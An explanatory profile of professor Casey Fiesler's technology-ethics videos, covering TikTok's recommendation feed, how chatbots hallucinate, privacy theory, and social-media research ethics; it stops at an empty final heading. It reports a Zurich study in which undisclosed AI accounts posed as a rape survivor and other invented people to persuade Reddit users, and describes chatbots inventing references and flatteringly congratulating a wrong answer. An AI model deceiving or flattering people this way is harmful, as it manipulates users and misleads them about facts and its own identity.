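# Casey Fiesler's Technology Ethics Videos on TikTok and YouTube

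## From YouTube advice to an ethics class on TikTok, 2020 to 2022

Casey Fiesler, a professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, explains the ethics of technology in short videos, mostly on TikTok, where she goes by Professor Casey. The videos run from a few seconds to about three minutes and cover questions such as how a recommendation algorithm works, why a hiring program might reject women, and what researchers may do with other people's posts. She posted the first one in November 2020.

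By then she had been studying online life for more than a decade. Her curriculum vitae (Fiesler, 2024) lists a psychology degree and a master's in human-computer interaction from Georgia Tech, a 2009 law degree from Vanderbilt, and a 2015 Georgia Tech doctorate in human-centered computing, the study of how people and computer systems shape each other. Her dissertation was about copyright law in online creative communities. Also in 2015, she joined Boulder as a founding member of its information science department, where she works on technology ethics and policy, online communities and the teaching of ethics to programmers. In 2021 the US National Science Foundation gave her a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career faculty. In a biography on her website, Fiesler says she used to write a lot of fan fiction and is happy to be called a fangirl.

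### How the For You feed finds an audience

TikTok opens on the For You feed, a screen where an algorithm picks videos for each user, mostly from accounts the user does not follow. Compare search. Someone who types "how to apply for a PhD" already has the question. Someone who subscribes to a channel has already picked the teacher. The For You feed needs neither, and a video can turn up in front of a person who has never heard of the subject. (YouTube recommends videos too, so the difference is one of degree, but on TikTok the recommendations are the front door.)

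TikTok published an outline of its recommendation system in June 2020. As Tech Brew (2020) explained it, the app first shows a new video to a small group of users, mixed in among more popular clips. If they respond well, TikTok shows it to a larger group, and so on until the response weakens. Tubefilter (2020) quoted the company as saying that it gives a lot of weight to whether a user watches a longer video to the end, and much less to whether the viewer and creator live in the same country. Neither follower count nor past success is a direct factor, although an account with a large following will still get more views. A video from a professor with no followers therefore gets the same initial test as anyone else's, and TikTok shows it more widely if strangers keep watching.

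All of this comes from TikTok itself, and creators cannot check it. When The Markup (2021) asked how often the algorithm changed and whether TikTok told creators, a spokesperson declined to comment. Brooke Erin Duffy, who studies digital labor at Cornell University, told the outlet that creators have "little to no recourse" when things change.

Fiesler likes that people can find her videos by accident. In Times Higher Education's *Academics turn to TikTok in search of new ways of engaging public* (2026), she said that "people stumble onto my content without necessarily looking for it", somewhere between a dancing video and a dog. In CU Boulder's *TikTok’s future* (2025), she gave a similar example with a cat and called the effect "magical". She also said the drawback is that people don't always know what signals they are giving, so someone who lingers on bad news gets more of it.

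JP King, who co-led a University of Toronto study of academics on TikTok, had already used the same example. In *TikTok teaching*, Morbia (2021) reports that King could imagine a teenager coming across one of Fiesler's videos among the dance trends and dog tricks and questioning Facebook for the first time. The teenager was hypothetical. The study reviewed academics' videos and more than 100 publications, and the report on it describes no interviews with viewers.

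### Leaving YouTube, mostly

Before TikTok, Fiesler wrote opinion articles and made YouTube videos, chiefly advice on getting into PhD programs. A YouTube commenter suggested that TikTok might widen her audience, and she tried it without much hope. "I didn’t think of TikTok as an educational platform," she said in CU Boulder's *TikTok Ethics*, a university profile from March 2022. "And then it surprised me."

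Fiesler stayed on TikTok because of its reach. In a video for a workshop of internet researchers in Dublin in 2022, she recalled how many more people her work reached there and how well the algorithm got it to the right ones. The gender balance of the audience was also entirely different from YouTube's. That difference matters to the purpose of her videos because part of her research is about getting a wider range of people into computing, and advice about doctoral programs can't change who applies if it only reaches people who were already going to apply.

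Fiesler continued to give academic advice and to use YouTube. *ACM-W NA Profile*, from ACM-W North America, part of the women's network of the main professional society for computing, introduces her as someone who uses TikTok to mentor PhD candidates. Her page of links for TikTok viewers sends future applicants to a YouTube playlist, with a warning that the advice best fits lab-based fields and American programs. Morbia reported that King compared YouTube to sitting in a lecture and TikTok to having a conversation. Fiesler seems to have used the two sites that way, with her TikTok videos leading some viewers to her YouTube videos.

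Within months, CU Boulder reported, several videos had hundreds of thousands of views, and one about a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok's algorithm had reached 1.3 million. The account had nearly 100,000 followers by March 2022 and almost 120,000 in January 2026.

The video's 1.3 million views amount to at least 13 for every follower the account had in March 2022. Unless her followers watched it more than six times each on average, most of the views came from people who did not follow her, as one would expect from the For You feed. The video reached at most 1.3 million people, since some views may be repeats. The view count is also a poor measure of how many people took anything in, because it can include those who swiped away after two seconds. According to the university profile, the figures were a sign that TikTok users craved insight into the ethics of their favorite platforms.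 That may be right, but a video about TikTok, shown on TikTok, has an audience already interested in the topic.

### A university course in one-minute pieces

In the autumn of 2021, Fiesler was teaching a course at Boulder called "Ethical & Policy Dimensions of Information, Technology & New Media", and she decided to run a version of it on TikTok that anyone could join. According to her CV, this was the sixth term she had taught the course at Boulder since 2016.

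The core of the class was a series of micro-lectures. On her links page, Fiesler calls it the "60-second at a time version" of the real one. TikTok no longer limited her to that length. It had raised its limit to three minutes in 2021 and would raise it to ten in 2022, according to Losh (2022) in *What I learned from spending three years researching TikTok*. The Toronto researchers advised academics to stay under a minute.

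Fiesler's TikTok class had a syllabus, and she invited viewers to read along as well as watch. The Toronto team had noticed that academic TikTok videos generally lack citations, a weakness Fiesler addresses with a links page that lists sources by topic. For "Why AI didn’t hire women", the page lists news coverage of the recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it was biased against women, research papers on bias in hiring software, and a field experiment on racial discrimination by human employers. Fiesler also puts some of the evidence in the videos themselves. Losh, a scholar of digital culture at William & Mary, described a trick in which a picture appears on the presenter's hand with the instruction "pause to read", and named Fiesler as someone who uses it to show screenshots from case studies.

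For questions, Fiesler held office hours on TikTok LIVE, the app's live-streaming feature. Viewers argued with each other in the comments.

The ethics class may not have been Fiesler's first TikTok class. Her links page also lists one on online communities, labeled "Spring 2021", and she taught that course at Boulder that term. She later used the syllabus format again for AI videos in *AI Ethics w/ Professor Casey*.

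It is hard to interest people in ethical theory when their feed is full of dog videos, so Fiesler introduced it by asking whether Batman should kill the Joker. The podcast Good Is In The Details (2020) set out the problem in an episode with the philosopher Mark D. White, who wrote a book on Batman's ethics and whose chapter on the Avengers is on Fiesler's reading list. The Joker has killed thousands of people, and Batman could stop him for good but refuses to kill him.

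A viewer who answers "obviously, yes" has probably compared one death with all the deaths to come. That is consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong. A viewer who says that Batman mustn't kill, whatever the Joker does next, is reasoning as a deontologist, who holds that some acts break a duty even when they would save lives. Viewers can reason in either way without knowing the terms. The same disagreement arises in technology, for example over self-driving cars, which the TikTok class also covered. People can disagree about whether a car's software should steer toward whichever crash kills the fewest people, or whether there are things it must never do to a bystander, even to save more lives.

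A one-minute video has room for the two basic positions on this question but little else. A consequentialist might well tell Batman not to do it, because more people could die in a city where masked men execute people on their own judgment. A deontologist might say that Batman has a duty to the next victims too. In a classroom, a student quickly raises one of these points, and the discussion improves.

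In a Twitter thread about the experiment, Fiesler wrote that two and a half hours of class became eight minutes of video. That is a ratio of about 19 to 1. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, eight minutes comes to about 1,200 words. The ratio exaggerates how much content was lost, because students do a good part of the talking in any ethics class, and the videos only had to replace the professor's part.

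Fiesler thought the format lost order, dialogue and nuance. In a course, week five can build on week four. TikTok's algorithm recommends each video separately, so a viewer may see the fifth lecture first and never see the other four, and every video has to make sense alone. The syllabus restored the sequence, but only for people willing to leave the feed and look for it, who least needed the feed to reach them. Comments and live sessions brought back some of the dialogue. Nuance is harder to restore because qualifications make a video longer, which gives viewers more time to swipe away.

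She gained practice in finding the core of a topic. With eight minutes instead of 150, a teacher can't put off deciding what the main point is.

### Does TikTok suppress some creators?

Fiesler's early videos criticized technology companies without treating them as villains, as in her response to a dispute in which critics accused TikTok of favoring white creators in its For You recommendations. TikTok's handling of content was also in the news more widely. Her press list, *Press & Public Scholarship*, includes a July 2021 *MIT Technology Review* article for which she gave an interview, with a headline about TikTok's "Endless Cycle of Censorship and Mistakes".

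In CU Boulder's profile, Fiesler answered that suppression could be intentional but doesn't have to be. People who design systems have biases, as everyone does. AI systems also learn from data, which can come from historical records that reflect past discrimination. On a platform like TikTok, much of the data is what users do. If enough people scroll past some creators and stop for others, the algorithm will learn to show the first group less often.

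The feed's rounds of testing can turn a mild bias among viewers into a large gap in reach, without anyone at TikTok intending it. Suppose two people make equally good videos, but because of viewers' habits, one person's videos clear each round only 90 percent as often as the other's. After five rounds, they reach the widest audience only 59 percent as often (0.9 to the fifth power). These figures are invented, but any such gap would grow with each round.

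Under Fiesler's explanation, TikTok is still responsible because it built the process that multiplies the bias viewers supply in this example. She said that the company had strategies available to reduce the resulting inequities, but didn't spell them out there. One possibility in this example would be to give a video a second test group before dropping it.

A creator whose views have collapsed may find this explanation a little too forgiving. Outsiders can't tell a deliberate policy from a biased audience, and the company, which could, wouldn't discuss its algorithm with The Markup. Creators can also lose an audience when a platform removes their posts. Fiesler's links page cites research by Oliver Haimson and colleagues on the disproportionate removal of posts by transgender, Black and conservative social media users. Viewers' scrolling habits can't explain removals as easily as low recommendations,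 since the platform itself removes the posts, whatever its reasons.

Fiesler told people who wanted a verdict on social media as a whole that it is both really good and really bad for people. She was still saying so in January 2025, with a US ban on TikTok days away. So a user can enjoy an app and still complain about it, and Fiesler thought that users who know how a platform works are better able to hold it to account. She told CU Boulder that she criticizes social media because she loves it, and that people should "critique the things we love because we want them to be better".

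## Explaining generative AI, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, Fiesler posted a video about a chatbot from the 1960s.

Fiesler already had videos about AI, such as the one on why a hiring program rejected women. A hiring program sorts existing résumés, while generative AI produces new text or images. ChatGPT introduced generative AI to millions of people who had never had a reason to wonder how such a system works.

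### ELIZA and the magic problem

"ELIZA, the OG chatbot", which Fiesler dates to 15 December 2022, is a history lesson, one of her recurring formats. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychoanalyst by following written rules. If a user typed that their mother made them sad, a rule matched the word "mother" and triggered a reply asking the user to say more about her.

In an early 2023 interview on Radical AI, a podcast about AI ethics, Fiesler explained why she had thought of ELIZA. Weizenbaum had noticed that the program dazzled people until someone explained it in plain language, and then "the magic crumbled away". She wanted the same for ChatGPT but thought it would be harder, because people who hear that it is fancy autocomplete also see it do things their phone's autocomplete doesn't, such as putting Sherlock Holmes on the Starship Enterprise. The other guest, University of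 Washington linguist Emily Bender, said this was because nobody has experience working with as much text as ChatGPT was trained on, or a feel for what the patterns in it can produce.

Fiesler returned to the history of AI on 11 April 2024 with a video on the Turing test. In the caption, she wrote that the original version "may not be exactly what you think". Alan Turing's 1950 paper describes a game in which a questioner uses written answers to work out which of two players is a man and which is a woman. Turing then asks what happens if a machine takes the man's part. By July 2025, Fiesler had also made a video on the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and the definition of "artificial intelligence".

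ELIZA is an appealing example because a viewer can understand how it works in a minute. But it could also mislead viewers into thinking that ChatGPT is ELIZA with more rules. Nobody wrote rules for ChatGPT's sentences, so viewers also need an explanation of how it produces them.

### How a chatbot cites a paper nobody wrote

Fiesler's video "How does ChatGPT work?" features Bender and draws on the Radical AI interview, so it dates from early 2023 at the earliest. The site AIhub posted the interview episode on 9 March 2023 as *The limitations of ChatGPT with Emily M. Bender and Casey Fiesler*.

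In the interview, Bender begins by explaining training. A large language model contains an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the system predicts the next word in a stretch of text and compares its prediction with the actual word. The training program then adjusts the parameters according to how far off the prediction was. This process repeats across a huge amount of text. OpenAI then trained the model further on dialogue and had people rate its answers, so that it learned to produce the next word of an answer that people would rate well.

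Nothing in that recipe looks up whether a sentence is true. Raters will catch some falsehoods, but only the ones they recognize.

Now ask the model for references. Fiesler did so by asking ChatGPT to write a Wikipedia entry about her, and she showed the result in a 2023 talk, Denver Museum of Nature & Science's *The AI Revolution and Misinformation*. The entry listed selected publications. The co-authors were people she really had written with, and the topics were ones she studies, but none of the papers existed. The entry also moved her bachelor's degree from Georgia Tech to its rival, the University of Georgia, and put her on a *Forbes* "30 Under 30" list. (She found that one a little flattering.)

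In such a reference, the likely next words after Fiesler's name are the names of her collaborators, because those names often appear beside hers. Then comes a year, and then a title about something like online communities or copyright. Each prediction is reasonable, but a real reference is an exact sequence of words, and one that is only nearly right doesn't refer to anything.

Suppose a title has eight words and the model has three plausible choices for each. That makes 6,561 possible titles. If the scholar has written 100 papers, and all of their titles are among the 6,561, fewer than 2 percent of the plausible titles belong to a real paper. These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't choose evenly. A famous paper's title appears so often in the training text that the model is much more likely to produce it than the alternatives, but most papers aren't famous.

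An invented reference also looks as good as a real one, because the model has learned form best. Fiesler told the Denver audience that the papers and honors in her entry "could exist because they sound right". She gave Radical AI another example. She asked ChatGPT for a statement of purpose for a biology PhD and slipped her own name into the list of biology professors. In the draft, the applicant was excited about Fiesler's research on plant genetics. That was a reasonable prediction, since a professor named in a biology application is nearly always a biologist.

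Other people end up checking the sources that chatbots provide. Bender had collected reports from archivists and medical librarians whom users had asked to find sources that ChatGPT had described. Fiesler, who warned students early on about made-up references, recalled one person answering that they found other sources and cited those instead. She replied that it sounded as if they were doing a big part of the assignment themselves.

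Fiesler thinks whether to use ChatGPT depends on how much a mistake would matter. A mistake about *Star Trek* is probably fine in a piece of fan fiction, but not one about a car you are about to buy. ChatGPT had also given her the false information that the Volkswagen Taos didn't come with all-wheel drive.

### Does web search fix it?

When Fiesler asked Google the Volkswagen question, she could see that the answer came from the manufacturer's website, but ChatGPT gave her no source to judge. That was her main objection to using ChatGPT for facts in early 2023, and she was right at the time. The objection no longer applies to many AI products. Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini ground their answers in internet search results, according to a Brooklyn College library guide.

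With search, the software finds some pages and adds text from them to the user's question, and the model predicts an answer from all of it. If one of those pages contains the title of a real paper, the model is now much more likely to copy that title than to make one up. The user also gets links to check.

By late August 2025, Fiesler had made a video on whether Perplexity and other AI-powered search engines hallucinate, or present false or invented content as fact. Answering a question is another of her formats, and here she includes the answer, "Yes," in brackets in the title.

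Sometimes the system misinterprets a real page. Shao (2025) reports in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the AI summary above its search results, cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. A model can also misstate an accurate page, because it still composes the summary by prediction.

In other cases the cited page itself is false. *The AI Slop Loop*, by lilyraynyc, describes a Perplexity answer about a Google update that never happened, the "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". Perplexity cited two AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and may have summarized them faithfully. A better model wouldn't necessarily have helped unless it was also better at recognizing worthless sources.

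Fiesler had worried in Denver about model collapse, in which AI systems train on AI output until they degrade into gibberish. The Perplexity case is a faster version of this loop, because one system can use another's fabrication as evidence without anyone training a new model. In 2023 she advised people to check anything important the way they would have looked it up before, perhaps using keywords from the chatbot's answer. That advice has held up well, and the links make it easier to follow if people open them.

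### "Fancy autocomplete" in 2026

Next-word prediction explains very well why a chatbot made up a reference in 2023, but it is a poor guide to what a chatbot can't do.

"It predicts the next word" describes the task a model trains on, and doing that task well can require a lot of ability. For example, if a worked solution to a math problem ends with the answer, the most reliable way to predict the last line is to do the math. Developers have also added training that rewards correct answers to problems that software can check. By 2026, AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open.

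So Fiesler's early remarks about math need their dates. Gernsbacher, who teaches a psychology course on the effects of the internet, reproduces a tweet from ChatGPT's early days in which Fiesler advised, "Don't use ChatGPT to help you with your math homework". In the 2023 talk, she described asking ChatGPT for a problem and giving it a wrong answer on purpose. It congratulated her. That is a fair report of a test on a 2023 system, but as a statement about language models in general it has expired. (The congratulations are partly a separate problem. People tend to like being agreed with, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree, however good its arithmetic.)

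Bender went further than Fiesler in the Radical AI interview. She doubted that these systems could ever become an accurate chat interface, and she predicted that products for things like medical questions would fail rigorous testing. The task the systems are trained on isn't enough to show that they could never become accurate. Fiesler mostly talked about limits "right now", which is easier to defend. Her prediction that the shine would wear off quickly was about people's reactions, and her low opinion of ChatGPT's fan fiction is partly a matter of taste.

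In June 2025, she made a video explaining the "illusion of thinking" paper, in which Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed on puzzles above a certain complexity. This finding also applied to the models of the time. Short videos stay online as models change, and viewers who see them in a feed may not check the date.

Some limits of generative AI will remain however much the technology improves. Around the start of 2026, Fiesler complained on Bluesky that many people seem to think it can work out exactly what a face looks like under a mask. It can produce a likely face, just as it can produce a likely reference. But if the photograph doesn't show the person's chin, and the system has no other picture of them, it can't determine what the chin looks like. Understanding this will stay useful to viewers longer than a list of things ChatGPT gets wrong.

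In the same post, she wrote that generative AI "is not magic", a point she has repeated since at least 2023. Curmudgucation's admiring blog post *Follow Casey Fiesler For AI Info* (2026) reports her as saying that AI "is magic" and can therefore be explained, evidently dropping a "not". The blogger recommends her series of two- to three-minute videos on how AI works as clear and comprehensible to a layperson.

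Some people still don't know that AI can make things up. Fiesler mentioned a recent commenter on Facebook who had no idea it could. She posts there because an older audience may not see educational videos about AI anywhere else.

### Meta's glasses and a theory of privacy

Fiesler also applies ideas from ethics to products. By early September 2025, she had applied "contextual integrity", a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to Meta's AI glasses, which have a camera in the frame.

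Under contextual integrity, whether it is acceptable to share information depends on the setting. A patient can appropriately tell a doctor about an illness, but if the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information has gone somewhere the patient had no reason to expect. Judging a case means asking who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, and on what terms. People often think of information as either private or public instead, which would mean that someone walking down a street has nothing to complain about if a stranger films them.

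In a café, you expect the people at the next table to see you and perhaps overhear you, but you don't expect a recording of your conversation to reach a company's servers, or a contractor to watch it there. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was facing a lawsuit after a study found its subcontractors viewing people's most intimate moments.

The theory also helps show whom the usual safeguards leave out. In *Meta glasses’ privacy protections neglect those being watched*, Swierczynski (2026) argues that Meta's protections focus on the wearer and overlook bystanders, and adds that the company reportedly sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Wearers can at least read the terms and choose the settings, while bystanders can't.

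One obvious difficulty is that expectations change. If enough people wear camera glasses, everyone may come to expect to be recorded, and recording would then seem to violate nothing. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow of information must also serve the purposes of the setting. If recording makes people in a café watch what they say, the café is worse for it, even if nobody is surprised.

Fiesler had described a similar case on Radical AI in 2023. Fan fiction writers had found signs that an AI writing tool had been trained on their stories, and some objected on privacy grounds. The stories were on the open internet, but the writers had meant them for a community with strong norms about who was reading.

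### A syllabus made afterwards

Fiesler built her AI ethics syllabus from videos she had already made, whereas she had cut an existing course into videos for the 2021 TikTok class. She had been posting about AI for nearly five years when she arranged the videos into what she called a "post-hoc curated collection". She shared a skeleton of the syllabus in June 2025, with an introduction that the site beSpacific reproduced in *AI Ethics with Professor Casey*. She gives 4 August 2025 as the official launch date.

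The syllabus has nine headings. The first eight cover the nature and abilities of AI; information literacy, including misinformation and disinformation; bias and fairness; intellectual property and data; labor and creativity; education; sustainability; and regulation. The ninth holds videos that Fiesler hasn't sorted yet.

Alongside the syllabus, Fiesler keeps a spreadsheet of news about AI ethics and policy, sorted into similar categories. She already had it in 2023, when she told the Denver audience that there was something new every day. A video on bias can stay useful for years if a teacher can pair it with a recent example from the spreadsheet.

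There is no heading for catastrophic risk or the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, but the headings alone don't show whether Fiesler covers these topics. Privacy has no heading either, yet she made a video about it a month after the launch. Videos about catastrophic risk could be under "Regulation" or among the uncategorized ones.

In the Denver talk in 2023, Fiesler called the focus on human extinction "a bit of a distraction" from existing harms such as misinformation, bias and job loss. She was thinking in particular of OpenAI, which had published a blog post calling for the governance of superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at everything, while making clear that such rules shouldn't apply to existing systems. Its chief executive was also supporting regulation in public while, she said, quietly lobbying against parts of the European Union's AI Act. She didn't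 want lawmakers to get so busy "regulating for the robot wars" that they neglected everything else.

This is a reasonable warning about lobbying, but it doesn't show how large the risk of extinction is, because a company can have a selfish reason for mentioning a real danger. The two concerns also don't always compete for the same effort, since a law requiring companies to test their systems before release could help with both.

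The weakest part is the timing. Fiesler said that superintelligence was several steps away and that "We have AI that can tell you what a dog is". This understated what AI could do even in 2023. Earlier that year, she had told Radical AI that she was "100% not surprised" that a chatbot could pass the bar exam. AI that proves open theorems is even further beyond recognizing animals. She did acknowledge that not everyone agreed with her and that it is important to look toward the future.

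### What the popular AI courses leave out

Someone who searches YouTube for an introduction to AI will probably get a different sort of education. *Visions of a Discipline*, a 2024 paper by Engelmann, Choksi, Fiesler and colleagues, examines the courses such a search turns up. The researchers searched for beginners' phrases such as "introduction to machine learning" and selected the 20 most-watched courses in English that lasted at least 15 minutes and taught at least one technical concept. The courses dated from 2014 to 2023 and together had 92 hours of video and about 49 million views.

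Seventeen of the 20 courses never mentioned ethics. The other three used the word 15 times in total, 11 of them in a single course. No course mentioned accountability or discrimination. "Bias" came up often, but it almost always referred to a number inside a model. In case a keyword search had missed something, the researchers also read the transcripts line by line and found no ethics taught under other names.

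They found that 18 courses gave an overly positive impression of AI, and 17 gave it human characteristics or compared it with people. Only seven discussed any limitations, and one of those warned that hallucinations can produce misleading information.

The researchers also looked for separate courses on ethics and found seven with at least 1,000 views each. These had 208,620 views in total, and the introductory courses had about 236 times as many.

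The study recommends raising an ethical issue when the technical concept brings it up, which doesn't require a philosophy lecture. Fiesler's Denver talk includes a good example. She used the task of telling cats from dogs, one of the most common illustrations in the courses, appearing in eight of the 20. She then asked her audience to imagine that every dog in the training data was a golden retriever, so that the system would classify her own dog as more like a cat. A very similar problem arises when a hiring program learns from decades of biased decisions. Explaining this takes a few sentences, and it also improves the machine learning lesson because it shows why the choice of data matters.

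The study describes what the courses contain but didn't test what viewers learned. Its 15-minute minimum also excluded short-form videos like Fiesler's. The study does show that she had little competition among the most popular introductions.

### "Just an AI hater"

People who make videos about the limitations of AI get accused of hating it. Around the start of 2026, when an essay about "AI denialism" by the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg was circulating, Fiesler objected on Bluesky that denialism is different from resistance or criticism. She added that her own comment sections were full of people calling her "just an AI hater". She replied that critique isn't hate, and that these commenters don't say what they think she got wrong.

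Fiesler would have welcomed a better objection. She wrote that agreeing that much AI output is slop but expecting AI to do good in the long run is a very different comment from calling her a hater.

The label doesn't fit her record very well. In Denver, she said she was "not anti-AI" and that she would like a future in which AI does enough of the work that people can work fewer hours for the same pay. She also thinks some companies adopt AI for bad reasons, a view that is compatible with liking the technology. In University of Colorado Boulder's *#Chatterbots* (2024), she said that people on social media had told her their employers felt they had to integrate AI as fast as possible, "even if it doesn’t make sense".

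It is hard to say how many of the hostile comments contain no argument, because that description is Fiesler's own and people remember the rude comments. The best place for a critic to look for an error is in what she said in 2023 about math and superintelligence.

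## Research ethics and platform policy in the news, 2021 to 2026

Fiesler criticizes both technology companies and researchers, including those who, like her, study other people's posts. When a study or platform makes people angry, she uses their anger as teaching material. In three controversies between 2021 and 2026, she did this mostly in writing, through a thread, a Bluesky post, a newsletter column and an article.

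### Tweets about mental health care

In June 2021, a team of London researchers published a study of tweets about crisis teams, the British services for people in a mental health emergency. By July, people on social media were objecting that nobody had asked the tweeters. Fiesler responded with a thread and recommended her article *Scientists Like Me Are Studying Your Tweets* (2019) as further reading. In it, she described online data as "just there for the taking" and included herself among the researchers taking it.

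The London team had been fairly careful. In a letter, *Acceptability of Using Social Media Content in Mental Health Research*, Morant and the study's other authors (2021) explained that they had university ethics approval, used only public accounts and recorded no usernames. They paraphrased tweets so that nobody could trace them, and left out specific personal difficulties. They also had a good reason to use Twitter, since researchers usually find interviewees through the services themselves. The tweets described worse experiences than the interviews did, including problems the interviews had missed.

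A survey Fiesler ran in 2016 with Nicholas Proferes, then at the University of Kentucky, partly explains why people felt wronged. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) announced the results in the week the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, when people were already asking who had been using their Facebook data.

In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, Fiesler and Proferes (2018) analyzed answers from 268 people who mainly used public Twitter accounts. Of these, 61.2 percent had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and about 65 percent thought researchers shouldn't be able to do so without permission. But when asked about a university researcher using one of their own tweets, 53 percent said they would agree, only 14 percent said they would refuse, and the rest said it would depend.

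The survey also suggests why paraphrasing didn't help the London team much. Some 26 percent of respondents would be uncomfortable if a paper quoted their tweet anonymously, but 67 percent would be uncomfortable if nobody told them about the study, which paraphrasing doesn't address. Respondents were also less comfortable with smaller datasets, with 21 percent uncomfortable having a tweet analyzed among millions and 47 percent among a few dozen.

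Under US rules, a study of public posts typically doesn't count as research on human subjects, because the researcher neither interacts with anyone nor collects private information. Many university ethics boards therefore don't review such studies. Fiesler's point is that a study can follow these rules and still violate people's expectations. Someone who tweets about a terrible night may know that anyone can read it but be writing for forty people who have had the same kind of night. She later applied the same idea, contextual integrity, to Meta's glasses.

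The survey provides only limited evidence. Fiesler and Proferes recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and nearly all the respondents were in the United States. Before asking respondents how they felt, the researchers told them that people whose tweets are used are mostly "never told", which may have made some of them more likely to feel annoyed. Fiesler and Proferes also said that attitudes alone can't determine whether a study is ethical.

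Asking permission also has drawbacks. People who answer a researcher's message may differ from those who don't, so a study meant to include people whom interviews miss could miss them too. A message from a stranger about a tweet written in a crisis could also be unwelcome. Fiesler and Proferes recommended asking when reasonably possible, and otherwise offering to remove people's tweets or telling them afterward. Telling people afterward is a weak remedy, since half the respondents in their study would still be uncomfortable.

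Morant and the other authors concluded that they wouldn't use a similar approach again without clear guidance on what people find acceptable. The same argument later came up over a paper on posts in r/schizophrenia, a Reddit forum. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, the forum required moderators to approve all research, but the researchers never contacted them. After complaints, the authors retracted the paper. The moderators then let users opt out of studies by putting a tag beside their names, but nobody did. Perhaps users didn't want to be labeled, but this also fits the Twitter survey, in which many more people wanted researchers to need permission than would have refused it.

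### The Reddit experiment

The London researchers read what people had already written. In the next case, researchers changed what people read.

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". Because users themselves record which replies changed their minds, the forum is convenient for anyone who studies persuasion.

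Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-powered accounts comment on 1,061 posts there without telling anyone. They described the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary of early results. Their software assigned each post at random to one of three treatments:

- Large language models saw only the post.
- The models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
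- A model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply, so that it would fit in with the forum's style.

The software produced 16 candidate replies for each post. An AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner 10 minutes to three hours later. The researchers reviewed the comments for harmful content.

The researchers analyzed 478 posts after excluding those that users had since deleted. Replies tailored to the poster won a delta 18 percent of the time, replies based on the post alone 17 percent, and replies in the forum's style 9 percent. Direct replies from human users won one about 3 percent of the time.

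That is a big gap, though the comparison favors the AI somewhat. Each AI reply was the best of 16, while the human figure includes hastily written replies. More than half the posts also dropped out of the analysis. The researchers partly addressed the uneven comparison by measuring the AI against individual users, and the tailored replies still did better than about 99 percent of them. Profiling users seems to have helped very little. The difference between 18 and 17 percent is well within the margin of error, so the study offers no good evidence that guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics made the replies more persuasive.

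In late April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum told its users about an experiment that had used AI-generated posts there. Accounts in the experiment had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Fiesler wrote on Bluesky that it was "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". She rejected the claim that the study was low risk because the researchers had manipulated people through deception and without consent. She also thought the users' reaction showed that the study had done harm.

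Fiesler's phrase "one of the worst" is easy to confuse with a headline that The Atlantic published a few days later, *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The headline quotes Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who has published with Fiesler, and who added "no contest". Fiesler appears later in the article, and her press page also lists a *Science* story on the case from 30 April.

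Fiesler compared the Reddit experiment with Facebook's "emotional contagion" study. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered users' News Feeds to see whether more or less positive content would change what they posted, and it did slightly. She told The Atlantic that people were upset about that too, but that the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal". Facebook had changed which posts people saw, whereas some Reddit users who had explained their beliefs got replies from invented people with painful histories.

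The researchers had a serious defense. Fraudsters and propagandists can already run accounts like these, so it helps to know how well they work. Earlier studies mostly used paid volunteers who knew someone was watching them, and people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently. The forum's users had asked for arguments against their views, and the researchers said that none of the comments advocated anything harmful. They admitted and apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

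This is a fair argument for hiding which comments came from an AI, but it doesn't explain why the AI had to pose as a rape survivor. Nor does it show that the researchers couldn't have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. The moderators might well have refused, but any request carries that risk. The gain in knowledge may also have been modest. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people.

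Fiesler's claim of harm is harder to measure. Users called the experiment "violating", though much of their distress came from finding out about it. The researchers always intended to tell people, so they had to count the effects of telling them, even if the comments themselves hurt nobody. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell, who has also worked with Fiesler, pointed to damage that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, which is that the forum may stop working if users can't trust that they are arguing with people. The researchers suffered too, and one reported receiving dozens of death threats.

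As in the London case, the researchers cited an ethics committee, writing that Zurich's had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, and that its advice wasn't binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and the insights as important. It later told Research Live that the committee would review studies more strictly (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). By the end of May, the researchers had apologized and said they wouldn't publish, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

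Fiesler used the case to teach other researchers. In July 2025 she, Jessica Vitak and Michael Zimmer published a column about it, *The Ethics of Consent* (2025), in a newsletter for human-computer interaction specialists, and Fiesler announced that the three would write there regularly. In October she gave a keynote in Norway at a workshop on the ethics of research with online communities. She, Zimmer, Gilbert and others had already analyzed 134 papers that used Reddit data and mentioned ethics for *Remember the Human* (2024).

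### TikTok's new privacy policy

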